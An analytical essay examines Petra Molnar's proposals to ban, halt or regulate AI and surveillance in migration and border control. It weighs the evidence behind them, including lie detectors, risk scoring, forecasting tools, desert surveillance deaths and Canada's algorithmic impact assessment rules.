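# Petra Molnar's proposals for governing AI in migration and border control

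## Who is Petra Molnar, and what has she proposed?

Petra Molnar is a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Toronto who studies how states use artificial intelligence (AI) and surveillance on people who cross borders. Since 2018 she has written a series of policy documents, some alone and some with a co-author, and has helped a coalition of campaign groups draft amendments to EU law. She wants governments to ban certain uses of the technology, halt others until independent assessors have shown that those uses do not violate human rights, and open the rest to public scrutiny. She calls the people affected "people on the move", a term that covers migrants, asylum seekers, refugees and undocumented people, because in her view the legal categories blur in real journeys.

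Molnar began working in migrant justice in 2008, as a settlement worker and community organiser, before moving into research. She is now associate director of the Refugee Law Lab, a joint project of York University's Centre for Refugee Studies and Osgoode Hall Law School that combines research with advocacy on how new legal technologies affect displaced people. Just Security's profile page, *Petra Molnar*, also lists a post at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society and advisory work for UN bodies. She co-runs the Migration and Technology Monitor, a multilingual archive of work on border technology that also supports projects by refugees and other people on the move.

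Molnar has written two books on the subject. *The Walls Have Eyes* (2024), written for general readers, draws on years of research in borderlands around the world. Saunders (2025), in *Book Review*, calls it the culmination of years of fact-finding about the violence of digital borders. *Border Necrotechnics* (2026) is an academic book, free to download so that the communities it documents can read it. In it, Molnar uses interviews and field observation to argue that border technologies not only "manage" migration but also produce suspicion along racial lines and give the police new reasons to act on it.

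### The technologies at issue

Much of this technology is automated decision systems, meaning software that makes official decisions or helps officials make them. Some of it is surveillance hardware that sends alerts. Molnar's proposals cover both, but she does not want every tool treated the same way.

In migration, predictive analytics means using large data sets to forecast where and when groups of people will move. In *The EU's AI Act and its Human Rights Impacts*, Molnar (2022) reports that Frontex, the EU's border and coast guard agency, has tested such tools. UN agencies also make forecasts, and accurate ones could help them put food and beds in the right place. Molnar objects to forecasts that serve interdiction, which means stopping people on land or at sea before they can reach a territory and ask for asylum.

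Automated risk assessment software scores or sorts individuals by their predicted danger or irregularity. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (*German Law Journal*, 2024) describes a British example in which a Home Office tool gave applicants of "suspect" nationalities a higher risk score, and officers then examined those applicants more closely.

Biometric databases store fingerprints, faces or irises and match them across countries. In *Technological Testing Grounds*, Molnar (2020) describes a case involving Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database. She interviewed Negasi (not his real name), a young Ethiopian, in Brussels. Belgian police had found him sleeping in a park and taken his fingerprints while he was in handcuffs. The prints matched an earlier asylum claim in Germany, and he spent 30 days in jail before Belgium deported him to Germany.

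AI lie detectors are a form of emotion recognition, software that its developers claim can infer feelings or truthfulness from the face, voice or body. The EU-funded project iBorderCtrl piloted one in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. A camera monitored travellers' faces while they answered a series of questions, and if the system rated a traveller as more suspicious, a human officer took over. The project conceded on its own website that the system would sometimes label honest people deceptive.

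Drones and towers are the most visible border technologies. Greece's Centaur system flies drones over refugee camps on the Aegean islands and links them to cameras and perimeter alarms. On the US–Mexico border, the authorities run surveillance towers, some with software that distinguishes people from livestock. Molnar thinks this hardware attracts too much attention. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Ghost Sharks, Robo-Dogs, and the Theater of Border Technologies* (2026), she warns that robot dogs and undersea drones, because they look like science fiction, can obscure "less visible but equally harmful projects" such as visa-sorting algorithms and biometric registration.

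### Four policy documents

The first document, *Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018), concerned Canada, which had been automating parts of its immigration system since at least 2014. It was addressed to the federal government on behalf of two University of Toronto bodies, the Citizen Lab and the law faculty's International Human Rights Program. Gill and Molnar relied on public statements, policies, records and drafts from the relevant departments, which they compared with practice in Australia and the United Kingdom. The two bodies had filed 27 access-to-information requests in February 2018 but were still waiting for responses when the report came out that September.

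The report makes seven recommendations. The central one is a freeze on buying, building or adopting any new automated decision system until the existing ones comply with a binding, government-wide standard. Existing systems could keep running during the freeze. The other six recommendations are a public inventory of systems in use, the standard itself, an independent oversight body, a public method for deciding which procedures are suitable for experiments, open source code by default, and a task force that includes academics and civil society.

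Two years later Molnar made a stronger demand in a report on Europe, *Technological Testing Grounds*. She was its sole author and published it with the Refugee Law Lab and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups whose members edited and reviewed the text. Over the summer and early autumn of 2020 she interviewed more than 40 people on the move in Brussels and Greece. The project also held 35 meetings and interviews with civil society organisations, officials, companies and academics. In recommendations to states and international organisations, Molnar calls for the "abolition" of automated migration technologies "unless and until" they pass independent human rights impact assessments and meet legal standards, and affected communities have had their say. Such an assessment examines which rights a system affects and whether the interference is lawful, necessary and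 proportionate. Despite the word "abolition", she is proposing a moratorium, since the halt ends once these conditions are met. This time the halt also covers systems already in use, and the state has to show that the conditions are met before switching them back on.

The third document is a short policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, dated June 2022, in a series run by the German Marshall Fund and two German foundations. It reports no new fieldwork. Molnar wrote it alone, but its demands came from a coalition. EDRi's *Regulating Migration Tech* sets out the same amendments, describes them as joint work, and thanks her by name. The draft Act classed migration technologies as "high risk", which would allow their use if certain duties were met. The coalition wanted some of them added to the Act's list of prohibited practices, and Molnar complained that the draft offered no way to ban even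 the worst.

The fourth, *Digital Border Governance* (McGregor and Molnar, 2023), addresses states and businesses everywhere. Lorna McGregor, a professor of human rights law at the University of Essex, was the principal investigator and Molnar a consultant, and they worked in collaboration with the UN human rights office. They drew on published research and on meetings with more than 70 experts, whom they do not name because the meetings were confidential. They mainly call on governments to assess border technologies publicly before adopting them, and to ban any whose harms no safeguard can adequately contain. They also want states to review all the technologies already in use and withdraw any that cannot meet human rights standards.

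### What the evidence can carry

Interviews and official papers are good evidence of what happens to people and how. In Negasi's account, forced fingerprinting led to a database match, which led to a deportation. One credible case is enough to show that such things happen. Interviews also record what a database audit would miss, such as when Kaleb, another man in the same house, said the asylum system made him feel "like a piece of meat without a life".

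The Brussels conversations don't establish how often such things happen. They took place in an occupied building sheltering undocumented people, most of them from Eritrea or Ethiopia, who were not a representative sample of Europe's migrants. Many also did not know which technologies they had encountered on the way. Someone refused at a border may not know whether the cause was a risk score, an officer's hunch or a missing document, so an interviewer can't find out by asking them. To calculate a lie detector's error rate, a researcher would have to compare its results with the truth in a known number of cases, but states and their suppliers control the records of what their systems did. McGregor and Molnar acknowledge these limits. They call their study "an initial mapping" and offer selected examples of possible harm, many of them from destination countries.

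The evidence is strongest on secrecy. Beyond the Canadian requests, McGregor and Molnar cite authorities elsewhere that did not answer freedom-of-information requests, or refused them on grounds of national security or a supplier's commercial interests. A government that will not publish error rates is in a weak position to criticize others for lacking them, so Molnar has a fair reason to put the burden of proof on the state. The secrecy supports disclosure and a temporary halt, but it is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, which needs a reason that would still hold if the published figures were good.

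### From "testing ground" to "working as designed"

In 2020, Molnar argued that governments try unproven systems on migrants first because they meet so little resistance there. Immigration law gives officials wide discretion and applicants little procedural protection, so a bad automated decision is hard to tell from an ordinary one and hard to challenge. People on the move have few resources for a lawsuit. States invoke emergency and national security, and companies invoke trade secrets. Her main example was Greece, where police gained new powers in 2019 to fly drones in border regions. Frontex chose the country in 2020 to pilot surveillance from a tethered balloon.

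She also pointed out that the EU paid for a machine to catch travellers who lie, while nobody was testing one to catch racist border guards or to find mistakes in refused asylum claims. She sees this choice as reflecting who has power over whom.

The Berkman Klein Center's *'Tech Doesn't Just Stay at the Border'* (2024) quotes Molnar describing the border as "a perfect laboratory for tech experimentation". She argues that technology tested there is later used elsewhere, and in an interview with the Texas Observer she gave robot dogs as an example. The US Department of Homeland Security announced in 2022 that it was training them for the Mexican border, and a year later New York's police unveiled their own.

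The documents clearly show that protections are weak. Molnar also argues that states create these legal "black holes" deliberately, but her evidence mainly shows that the gaps suit them. McGregor and Molnar stress in 2023 that the space is not quite lawless, because human rights law binds states at the border as it does elsewhere, but states do not follow it. Either way, the remedy is more law and better testing, which the freezes of 2018 and 2020 were meant to force.

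By 2026 her account had become darker. *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (Molnar, 2026) begins at the grave of Sumaya Mohammadi, a 28-year-old Afghan who died in Evros, the Greek region on the Turkish border. Molnar argues that cameras, drones and sensors push people like her into terrain that kills them, and that officials then record the deaths as accidents of geography. She writes that these deaths are "the system actually working as designed", not malfunctions. She uses the term "border necrotechnics" for the automated systems, databases and surveillance through which states and companies decide whose lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled". The term builds on "necropolitics", the philosopher Achille Mbembe's name for a sovereign's power to expose some populations to death. Molnar traces border necrotechnics to colonial rule,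 which also registered bodies and restricted movement by race.

The claim seems to conflict with her statement in the Weizenbaum Institute's *AI and Surveillance at the Border* (2024) that the technology "doesn't actually work at all," but both can be true. A lie detector may fail to detect lies, and a wall of sensors may fail to stop migration, yet both may still make the journey harder and more frightening.

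"Designed" is the harder word to interpret, because it could mean that planners intend the deaths or that they foresee them and carry on. Molnar's evidence mostly concerns the second meaning. She cites geographers who found that deaths in the Arizona desert rose sharply after surveillance towers went up, as crossings moved to more remote ground. In 2020 she made the stronger claim that border policies using new surveillance had doubled the deaths. The geographers' finding, as she cites it, is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the number of people crossing or in other enforcement could also explain the rise. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a state that keeps building towers after researchers have described it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the deaths.

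Her most recent case is Ceuta, the heavily fortified Spanish city on the Moroccan coast. In late July 2026, tens of thousands of people swam around its breakwaters, and at least 88 died in waters heavily monitored by cameras and patrol boats. Guillaud (2026), in *Sortir des nécrotechniques des frontières*, later put the death toll at more than a hundred. Within days, 22 EU governments called for stronger external borders. Ceuta shows that dense surveillance does not by itself keep people alive, but the death toll alone does not show whether fewer cameras would have meant fewer deaths that week.

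Molnar accepts that if the system works as designed, testing it more carefully will not help much. She ends the article by describing migration from formerly colonised countries as partial repayment of what empire took, before turning to policy. She wants governments to end the trade-secret protection that lets suppliers hide error rates, make procurement transparent, and commit to a moratorium on border technologies that contravene human rights principles. She calls these steps "just the start" and expects reform to fail unless it confronts the logic of the border itself. The moratorium is worded more narrowly than the 2020 proposal, which would have stopped every automated system until the state had proved its case. It covers only technologies that breach human rights, and the article does not specify who would decide which technologies do so.

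## Which uses would she ban or halt, and why?

Molnar's moratorium ends once a technology meets its conditions, while a ban stays in place however much the technology improves. Secrecy justifies a temporary halt, but a ban needs an argument that would hold even if the technology tested well. She has such an argument for some technologies but not for others.

### The moratorium

In 2020 Molnar extended the proposed Canadian freeze on new systems to states and international organisations in general. Her conditional call for "abolition" also covers systems already running. She explained that it puts the burden of proof "squarely with states and developers", who would have to show that a system is justified, necessary and not harmful to marginalised communities.

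When nobody outside the government has good evidence about a tool, the burden of proof decides whether it stays in use. Suppose a visa-scoring tool has run for three years, the ministry won't release its error rates, and a refused applicant suspects bias. If the applicant has to prove harm, the tool keeps running because the ministry holds the evidence. Making the ministry justify the tool would suspend it until the ministry opens its files, which gives the ministry a new reason to publish.

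Taken literally, the 2020 wording requires too much, since nobody can prove that a system will never harm any marginalised community. McGregor and Molnar proposed a more workable standard in 2023. They also put the burden of proof on states and businesses, but the state can meet it by showing a legal basis, a real need, and no less intrusive way of meeting that need, so a system that interferes with privacy, for example, can still pass.

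They also changed what sets off a halt. While a state reviews its existing systems, it should stop using any that is "alleged to produce human rights harms". They don't specify who has to make the allegation or how credible it must be. Campaigners have made allegations against nearly every kind of border technology, so if any complaint is enough, the rule amounts to the 2020 halt, and if not, somebody has to screen the complaints.

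### The ban list of 2022

The bans came with the EU's draft AI Act. In the German Marshall Fund's *The EU AI Act Proposal* (2022), Molnar lists what the coalition wanted the Act to prohibit:

- software that scores or profiles individuals using "personal and sensitive data";
- AI lie detectors;
- forecasting tools used for the "interdiction, curtailment, and prevention of migration";
- remote biometric identification and categorisation in public spaces, including at borders.

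These demands would have classified a longer list of uses as high-risk but still allowed them: all other risk assessments and forecasts, other biometric identification systems, and AI for border surveillance. The surveillance towers and the fingerprint match that led to Negasi's deportation would have stayed legal.

The wording on risk assessment is hard to apply because it is unclear whether personal data alone triggers the ban or the data must also be sensitive, such as ethnicity or religion. Almost any score for an individual uses personal data, so the first reading leaves almost nothing in the high-risk category. Under the second, a ministry could still score people on their travel history. Elsewhere in the brief, Molnar describes the target of the ban as individual risk assessments "for the purposes of refugee or immigration applications", which is even broader.

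### A test for bans

In 2023, McGregor and Molnar proposed a general test for bans, which could also apply to new technologies that a list written for one law doesn't cover. Under their test, a technology should be banned if its makers designed it to get around human rights standards, if it can't be built without that effect, or if it undermines the essence of a right. In law, undermining the essence of a right means leaving it without content, which a state can't justify even though it can often justify limiting a right.

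According to McGregor and Molnar, the EU-funded pilot iBorderCtrl combined several tools, including an AI lie detector, face matching, iris and palm-vein scans, and document checks. Only the lie detector is a candidate for this part of the ban. They report nothing to suggest that its makers set out to evade human rights law, so the case for banning it depends on the other two grounds.

McGregor and Molnar call emotion recognition technologically flawed and highly likely to discriminate. If faces don't reliably reveal lies, a better camera won't help, and the machine will respond to other things, such as nerves or cultural habits of expression. Even a fairly good detector would mostly flag honest people, because most travellers are honest. If 100 of 10,000 travellers are lying, and the machine is right nine times in ten about liars and honest people alike, it will flag 90 liars and 990 honest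 travellers. Eleven out of every twelve people it flags will be telling the truth.

A flagged traveller could be detained or refused asylum. Even if the flag only leads to a few more questions, the officer asking them now believes a machine has caught the traveller lying.

These arguments rest on the machine's errors, so in principle they wouldn't apply to a much better one. McGregor and Molnar also argue from freedom of thought. They hold that trying to infer what someone thinks or feels interferes with that freedom, and accuracy would make the intrusion worse. But border officers have always tried to judge whether people are lying, so anyone who objects only to the machine has to argue that reading involuntary facial movements takes something the traveller never chose to disclose. That's a reasonable position, though McGregor and Molnar don't spell it out. Together, these two lines of argument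 make the lie detector the clearest case for a ban.

On visa scores that use nationality, McGregor and Molnar rely on the UN human rights office, which has called for a ban on AI that sorts people into groups on prohibited discriminatory grounds. They add that risk assessments can sort people this way when they use nationality, ethnicity, race or religion.

Nationality is the awkward item on that list, because immigration law routinely distinguishes by nationality. Whether a traveller needs a visa, for example, usually depends on their passport. A ministry could argue that its score does the same thing. The best reply is that a visa rule applies openly to everyone with a given passport, while a score uses the passport to predict how one person will behave.

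Deleting the nationality field might not fix the problem, since birthplace, language and past travel carry much of the same information. To find out, a developer would have to remove the field and compare results across nationalities. The score would meet the test for a ban only if an unjustified gap remained whatever the developer tried, because that would show that nobody can build it without discriminating. Only the government and its supplier have the data to check this, so for now a moratorium on the score until they have checked is a stronger demand than a ban.

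A forecast of arrivals meets none of the grounds for a ban, at least when its makers intend it for relief work. It involves no decision about anyone, it needs no personal data, and an aid agency can use it without affecting anyone's rights. McGregor and Molnar include prediction among the uses that carry "substantial human rights risks", but they don't give it as an example of something to ban.

If a forecast shows that 150 people are likely to arrive next month, a charity can use it to find 150 beds, but a government can also use it to send another patrol boat. The coalition therefore defined its ban on predictive analytics by purpose, as one on its use for the "curtailment and prevention" of migration, but its members drew the line in different places. In their opinion article *The AI Act*, Molnar and Chander (2022) asked for a ban on predictive analytics "if used to facilitate pushbacks",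 which force people back without examining their claims and are already illegal. The coalition's wording covers far more, including lawful measures that a government takes to reduce arrivals.

### The dispute over the EUMigraTool

In September 2022, a group of organisations and academics published Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*. It demanded that ITFlows, an EU-funded research project, withdraw its EUMigraTool, which forecasts how many people will seek asylum in EU countries. Molnar signed in her own name and gave her title at the Refugee Law Lab, but the lab itself did not sign. Statewatch, another signatory, credits Access Now, a digital rights group, with drafting and coordinating the letter.

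The signatories accepted that the consortium intended the tool only for humanitarian use by charities and municipalities that receive asylum seekers. They objected that the safeguards wouldn't stop state authorities from exploiting it, and that the project made migration prediction look respectable. They also argued that Europe's failures towards migrants don't come from a lack of information. They wanted the consortium to stop developing any system that legislators were considering for "strict regulation" under the AI Act.

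This goes well beyond the brief that Molnar published the same year, which would have allowed humanitarian forecasts subject to duties. The coalition wanted strict regulation of those forecasts. One can hold both positions, for example by arguing that nobody should release such a tool before the duties exist. But the signatories' statement that mitigation measures "will simply not be enough" is an argument for a ban.

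*Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos, 2024) describes a forecasting tool from its developers' side. The tool collects news headlines about countries of origin, translates them, removes country names and sorts them into topics. A neural network combines those topics with past asylum figures to predict a range for the coming month. In the developers' example, it predicts that 100 to 150 asylum seekers will reach Italy from Mali and that 60% will be women, so charities can prepare enough beds and suitable medical and hygiene supplies.

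They tested the model against records for seven countries of origin and eight destinations, from March 2018 to June 2022. They measured each forecast's error as a share of the actual number, then took the median. If 1,000 people arrive and the tool predicted 800, the error is 20%. They report accuracy of "up to 80%" and good results where traffic between two countries was very heavy. It is unclear how far a charity could trust a forecast of 100 to 150 people.

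Seventeen NGOs helped design and test the tool. Many expected it to help them allocate staff and money, but some said a month's notice was too short, and others said they didn't handle emergencies at all. These were opinions about usefulness, and Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos don't measure whether anyone received better shelter because of a forecast.

To prevent misuse, the developers gave policymakers no access to the tool and ruled out merging it with other forecasting systems, most of which governments own. However, they also published reports every six months to inform policymakers of the main trends, so governments still got some information from the project. The developers tried to place the tool with the Danish Refugee Council, which had no capacity to take it on, and the project is now on hold.

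Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos give no instance of a border force using the tool, so the danger the signatories described remained hypothetical. The signatories' broader worry about prediction is better founded, since governments already run their own systems. But that weakens the case for withdrawing the charities' tool, because if border forces can forecast arrivals anyway, only the charities would lose their forecasts.

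### Surveillance and deaths in the desert

Molnar's charge that border surveillance kills rests on the work of a small group of geographers in southern Arizona.

In *Mortality, Surveillance and the Tertiary “Funnel Effect” on the U.S.-Mexico Border* (2021), Chambers, Boyce and colleagues studied one busy corridor. They estimated the energy a person burns walking each route and compared this with changes in border infrastructure and the places where searchers had found human remains. They found a significant correlation between the location of surveillance, the routes people took and the location of the remains.

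Three of the researchers described the work in The Hill article *Democrats’ ‘smart border’ technology is not a ‘humane’ alternative to Trump’s wall*. They had studied SBInet, a network of towers, cameras, radar and ground sensors. The United States appropriated $3.7 billion for it between 2006 and 2011, then cancelled it. After the towers went up, the places where remains were found shifted towards routes that were out of the towers' sight and much harder to walk. At least 1,267 people died crossing southern Arizona in those years, most of them from exposure. Between 2008 and 2011, the number of deaths per 100,000 Border Patrol apprehensions nearly tripled.

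Molnar overstates that figure. In York University's *Deadly border technologies are increasingly employed to violently deter migration* (2024), she credits the geographers with documenting a "threefold increase in deaths", but the figure that nearly tripled was the number of deaths per 100,000 apprehensions. That rate can rise without any more deaths if apprehensions fall. With invented numbers, 200 deaths is a rate of 67 per 100,000 if there are 300,000 apprehensions, and 200 per 100,000 if there are only 100,000. A higher rate may still mean that each journey has become deadlier, but it could also mean that agents are catching a smaller share of those who cross.

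*Bodily Inertia and the Weaponization of the Sonoran Desert* (Boyce, Chambers and Launius, 2019), by the same researchers, supports the claim about routes with different data. It uses 4,847 log entries from No More Deaths, a group that leaves drinking water in the desert. The entries cover 512 water sites between 2012 and 2015 and show people moving over increasingly rugged ground. However, the government had already cancelled SBInet by then, and the researchers attribute the shift to enforcement pressure in general.

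The main difficulty is isolating the effect of the towers, because fences went up in the same region over the same period. In *The corral apparatus*, Boyce and Chambers (2021) modelled walls, checkpoints and towers together across two corridors and found a meaningful relationship with the pattern of deaths, but a combined model can't show what the towers did alone. They also found that officials had repeatedly stated an intention to "funnel" people towards remote and difficult routes. They interpret the aim as deterring people, not killing them. This supports part of Molnar's "working as designed" claim, because officials intended the hardship even if they didn't intend the deaths.

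The death counts are too low. The Binational Migration Institute (2024), at the University of Arizona, notes that they include only deaths on the US side that officials learn of. The number of crossings is also changing again. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration is quickly building a "smart wall" of steel fencing, sensors, cameras and towers while crossings are at their lowest in decades. With fewer crossings, total deaths could fall even if each attempt became more dangerous.

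There is fairly good evidence that surveillance moves people onto harder ground, but only weak evidence on how many more die as a result. The 2022 list would only have regulated border surveillance, although Molnar alleges more deaths from it than from any other use. The 2023 test could support more than regulation. If any tower that works well drives people into the desert, then nobody can build one without endangering life, "even if unintentional", as McGregor and Molnar put it. But a camera can also find someone dying of thirst. McGregor and Molnar accept that technology could help to protect people at borders, but they cite UN findings that maritime drones have let states detect boats while staying too far away to rescue the people on them. A government that wanted to keep its towers could start by showing how often they lead to a rescue.

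### What a ban or a halt could cost

In *Artificial Intelligence in Migration Management*, Molnar writes that supporters expect the technology to shorten backlogs, reduce identity errors and improve preparation for large arrivals. She responds by calling for precaution, meaning testing, oversight and public debate before the technology is used. This is a sound response to promotional claims, but it doesn't answer every objection.

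Human officers are biased too, and an auditor can't inspect an officer's hunch but can give a scoring system the same application twice, changing only the nationality, and compare the results. McGregor and Molnar reply that software doesn't remove human prejudice, because it can learn from prejudiced records and officers may then defer to the result because it looks objective. They also cite a warning from US research on detention that designers could weight a risk tool so that even low-risk migrants end up detained. These criticisms hold for systems that outsiders can't test. But if a government opened its scoring tool to auditors and it treated applicants more fairly than officers did, a permanent ban would keep the less fair method in place. This argument against a ban is much weaker for lie detectors, because the measurement itself is in doubt.

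AI might also reduce wrongful refusals. A tool could search rejected asylum claims for ones resembling those that succeeded on appeal, and send them back for review. A false alarm would take some staff time, while a correct flag might save a life. Molnar asked in 2020 why governments weren't using technology to catch such errors. But this tool would profile individuals using highly sensitive data, so the 2022 list, read broadly, would prohibit it. The 2020 moratorium would at least delay it, leaving people wrongly refused in the meantime without its help. Exempting tools that can only reopen cases would solve most of this problem, but Molnar doesn't propose that.

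Placement software recommends where to settle refugees, for example by estimating where each person is most likely to find work. Some of the charities that Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos surveyed wanted data on migrants' skills and education to match people with places short of workers. Such software doesn't score anyone as dangerous or irregular, so the ban on risk assessment wouldn't necessarily cover it. A moratorium on all automated migration technology would halt its use until it passed an assessment. That delay is easier to defend if refugees can't refuse the recommended town, because a poor match could leave them stuck there.

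Enforcement is the hardest problem for the ban on forecasts. An inspector can check whether an airport has a lie detector, but to show that a forecast contributed to an interdiction, the inspector would need to know who received it, what orders followed, and whether the patrol would have sailed anyway. The agency can always say it wanted the forecast for planning rescues. The signatories of the EUMigraTool letter avoided this problem by opposing the tool for any purpose, which meant giving up the help it might have offered in preparing beds. A narrower rule would deny forecasts to border forces but allow the bodies that run shelters to use them. Inspectors could check compliance from contracts and access logs, but the rule would fail wherever the same ministry runs both the shelters and the patrols.

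## What would she require of the systems that remain and the companies that sell them?

Some border technology would fall outside Molnar's bans and meet the conditions of her moratorium. Her most detailed rules for it are in the 2023 study, where McGregor and Molnar describe a procedure that starts before a government looks at any product and continues for as long as the system runs. In other documents, she adds demands about registers, source code and public funding.

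### One visa tool, from proposal to complaint

Suppose a ministry takes eleven weeks to decide a visa application and wants to cut that to six. It wants software that scores how likely each applicant is to overstay, so that officers can approve the low scorers quickly and spend their time on everyone else.

Before inviting bids, the ministry would have to publish this reason and a first human rights impact assessment showing that the tool is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

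The scoring is lawful only if a law authorizes it clearly enough for applicants to foresee it. A general power to "administer visas" may be too vague, in which case parliament would have to pass a more specific law. If the country's data protection law exempts border agencies, the government has to fix that too.

The tool is necessary only if nothing less intrusive would achieve the same goal, and McGregor and Molnar want the comparison to include non-technical options. If the ministry could meet its six-week target by hiring forty more officers, or by dropping a form that nobody reads, the tool isn't necessary.

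Proportionality means weighing the benefit against the harm. Saving applicants five weeks is a benefit, but it probably doesn't justify a tool that also leads officers to refuse 2,000 genuine visitors a year. The ministry must also show that it will collect only the data it needs, use that data only for visas, and not share it with other agencies.

If the proposal passes, each company that bids should submit its own impact assessment. The state still has to obtain a separate one from an independent body, which consults migrants and refugees and examines the companies as well as their software. The ministry publishes the independent assessment in full before choosing a supplier. It then discloses who will run the system and who will see the data, and updates the assessment.

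Once the tool is running, an oversight body can demand whatever information it needs, and the supplier can't withhold it as a trade secret. If the tool breaches human rights standards, the body can order the ministry to suspend it or stop using it altogether. Independent bodies also collect migrants' views anonymously, since people who need a visa may be afraid to criticise the ministry that issues it.

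An applicant who suspects a bad score could go to a complaints body whose decisions are binding. The ministry would have to explain, in terms the applicant can follow, whether and how the score affected their rights. McGregor and Molnar recognise that a state may deport someone before experts have finished analysing the system. They would therefore make whoever uses the technology responsible for explaining it. They don't ask the state to delay the deportation until the complaint is settled, although a delay would protect the person better.

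McGregor and Molnar would let the oversight body stop a running system, but they give nobody outside the government a veto over buying one. They say public scrutiny must "allow for the possibility" that the state won't go ahead, but a ministry could publish a damning assessment and still sign the contract. They also don't specify who appoints the independent assessor, who may hope for more work from the same ministry.

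Most border technology is already in use and never went through anything like this. McGregor and Molnar therefore want every state to publish an inventory of its systems and assess each one both alone and together with the others. For example, an assessor might find a visa score tolerable on its own, but not if the border police also receive it and link it to a fingerprint database.

### Registers and source code

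People cannot challenge a system they don't know exists. In 2018, Gill and Molnar asked Canada for a complete, regularly updated public report on every automated decision system in its immigration and refugee system. Two years later, Molnar asked states and international organisations to report publicly on technology in development as well as in use, and to give their reasons for it. She suggested public registers as one way to do this.

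Gill and Molnar also wanted the government to publish the source code of its automated decision systems by default, even when a private company had written it. They allowed limited exceptions for privacy and national security, but none for trade secrets. The national security exception could cover a lot at a border, because governments describe much of what they do there as security.

If a model has learned from past visa decisions, the source code used to train it won't show whether Nigerian applicants get worse scores. An auditor would need to test the finished model.

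Publishing the details could also help people cheat. *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* (Alota, 2026) reports that Canada's immigration department acknowledges finding fraudulent applications made with AI, but won't describe the techniques because operational details could help people avoid detection. That's a fair reason to keep some fraud checks secret, but it doesn't justify hiding error rates. A forger gains little from learning that a tool wrongly flags 8% of students. The 2023 procedure handles this better than open code does, because overseers can see everything while the public reads the assessments.

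### What the companies would have to do

In 2020, Molnar asked governments to review how they buy border technology, including their support for monopolies and for international companies with "dubious human rights records". She didn't define "dubious" or propose a blacklist.

McGregor and Molnar later extended the whole assessment procedure to donated technology and trials. Otherwise, a free system can bypass the tender, which is often when someone first asks what the system is for. By the end of a trial, officers may depend on the software, and the ministry may find it easier to start paying for it than to remove it.

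Molnar also wanted conditions on public funding. Applicants would have to show that their technology doesn't violate fundamental rights. Experts on those rights would help decide what to fund, and the public could challenge the decisions. These conditions might have stopped the EU from paying for iBorderCtrl's lie detector. They would be harder to apply to basic research, because nobody yet knows how governments will use the results.

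Companies also have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid harming people's rights and address any harm they are involved in, even where local law doesn't require it. The principles aren't legally binding, but a ministry can give them force by refusing to consider bids that don't include an impact assessment.

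The ministry needs staff who understand the technology well enough to judge that assessment. In *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, a set of slides on the 2018 report, Molnar warns that governments without such staff may rely too heavily on the private sector. She calls it irresponsible to adopt complex new tools that nobody in-house can evaluate.

The 2020 and 2023 recommendations contain no rules on lobbying by companies. McGregor and Molnar want people to receive reparation for harm, but they don't say how a state and its supplier should split the cost, so each could blame the other.

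### Do vendors choose the problems?

Molnar thinks companies influence which problems governments try to fix, as well as what they buy. She asked a Canadian parliamentary committee why the private sector gets to determine "what we innovate on and why". She also told it that Canada had tested AVATAR, an AI lie detector similar to iBorderCtrl's. An essay from the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, makes a similar argument about trade fairs such as the World Border Security Congress, where companies promote drones, robot dogs and radar to governments.

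A US budget law passed in July 2025 gives this argument some support. Congress provided about $6.2 billion for border technology but barred spending it on surveillance towers that Customs and Border Protection had not accepted as able to work autonomously. Anduril, a defence technology company, was already selling autonomous towers to the agency. The law favoured one kind of product, although its text doesn't show whether a company asked for that condition.

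Canada's visa software is a counterexample because no vendor had to invent the problem it addressed. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* traces the department's use of AI to an analytics centre it set up in 2013. Managers approved AI-based models in 2017 because visa applications were rising. Rules for vendors would have done little about the department's own experiments.

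McGregor and Molnar list several other reasons why states adopt border technology. For example, the UN Security Council requires states to collect biometric data and passenger records, and some governments attach technology to the aid they give other countries. Companies are therefore one of several influences, and they probably influence hardware more than software that a ministry builds itself. Requiring a ministry to publish its reason for adopting technology before it looks at products helps in both cases, because the public can then ask whether the problem needs technology at all.

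### What happened in Canada

Canada now has a version of the binding standard that Gill and Molnar wanted. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department has to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. Gill and Molnar had examined the Treasury Board's drafts while writing their report, so the standard isn't solely a result of the report. The immigration department has meanwhile extended automation to more of its visa and residence programmes, and says it has assessed more than 7 million applications this way.

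The assessment is a questionnaire that the department fills in itself. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it. The percentage of the possible risk points that the department scores determines the system's impact level, from I (little or none) to IV (very high). If the department earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures, it can deduct 15% from its risk score.

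The deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points has 53% of the maximum, which makes it Level III, or "high impact". After the deduction it has 76.5 points, or 45%, and drops to Level II, where the requirements are lighter.

Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. The less a department knows about a system, the safer the system looks on the risk questions. Molnar wants the opposite, because she puts the burden of proof on the state.

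Her procedure differs in timing and independence too. A Canadian department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before production, but the final version may come after the contract if the department is buying the software. Some systems need peer review, but the department still writes the assessment. The score determines which safeguards the department must add, but no score by itself rules a system out.

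The immigration department's tools pick out simple, low-risk applications so that officers can decide them faster, but the department doesn't let the tools refuse an application or recommend refusal. That prevents the most obvious harm, but applicants can still lose out by not being picked. If the software rarely treats files from one country as simple, people from that country will wait longer, and an officer might be suspicious of a file because the software didn't pick it. The department says it has published more algorithmic impact assessments than any other federal body, which at least gives outsiders a starting point for examining the tools.

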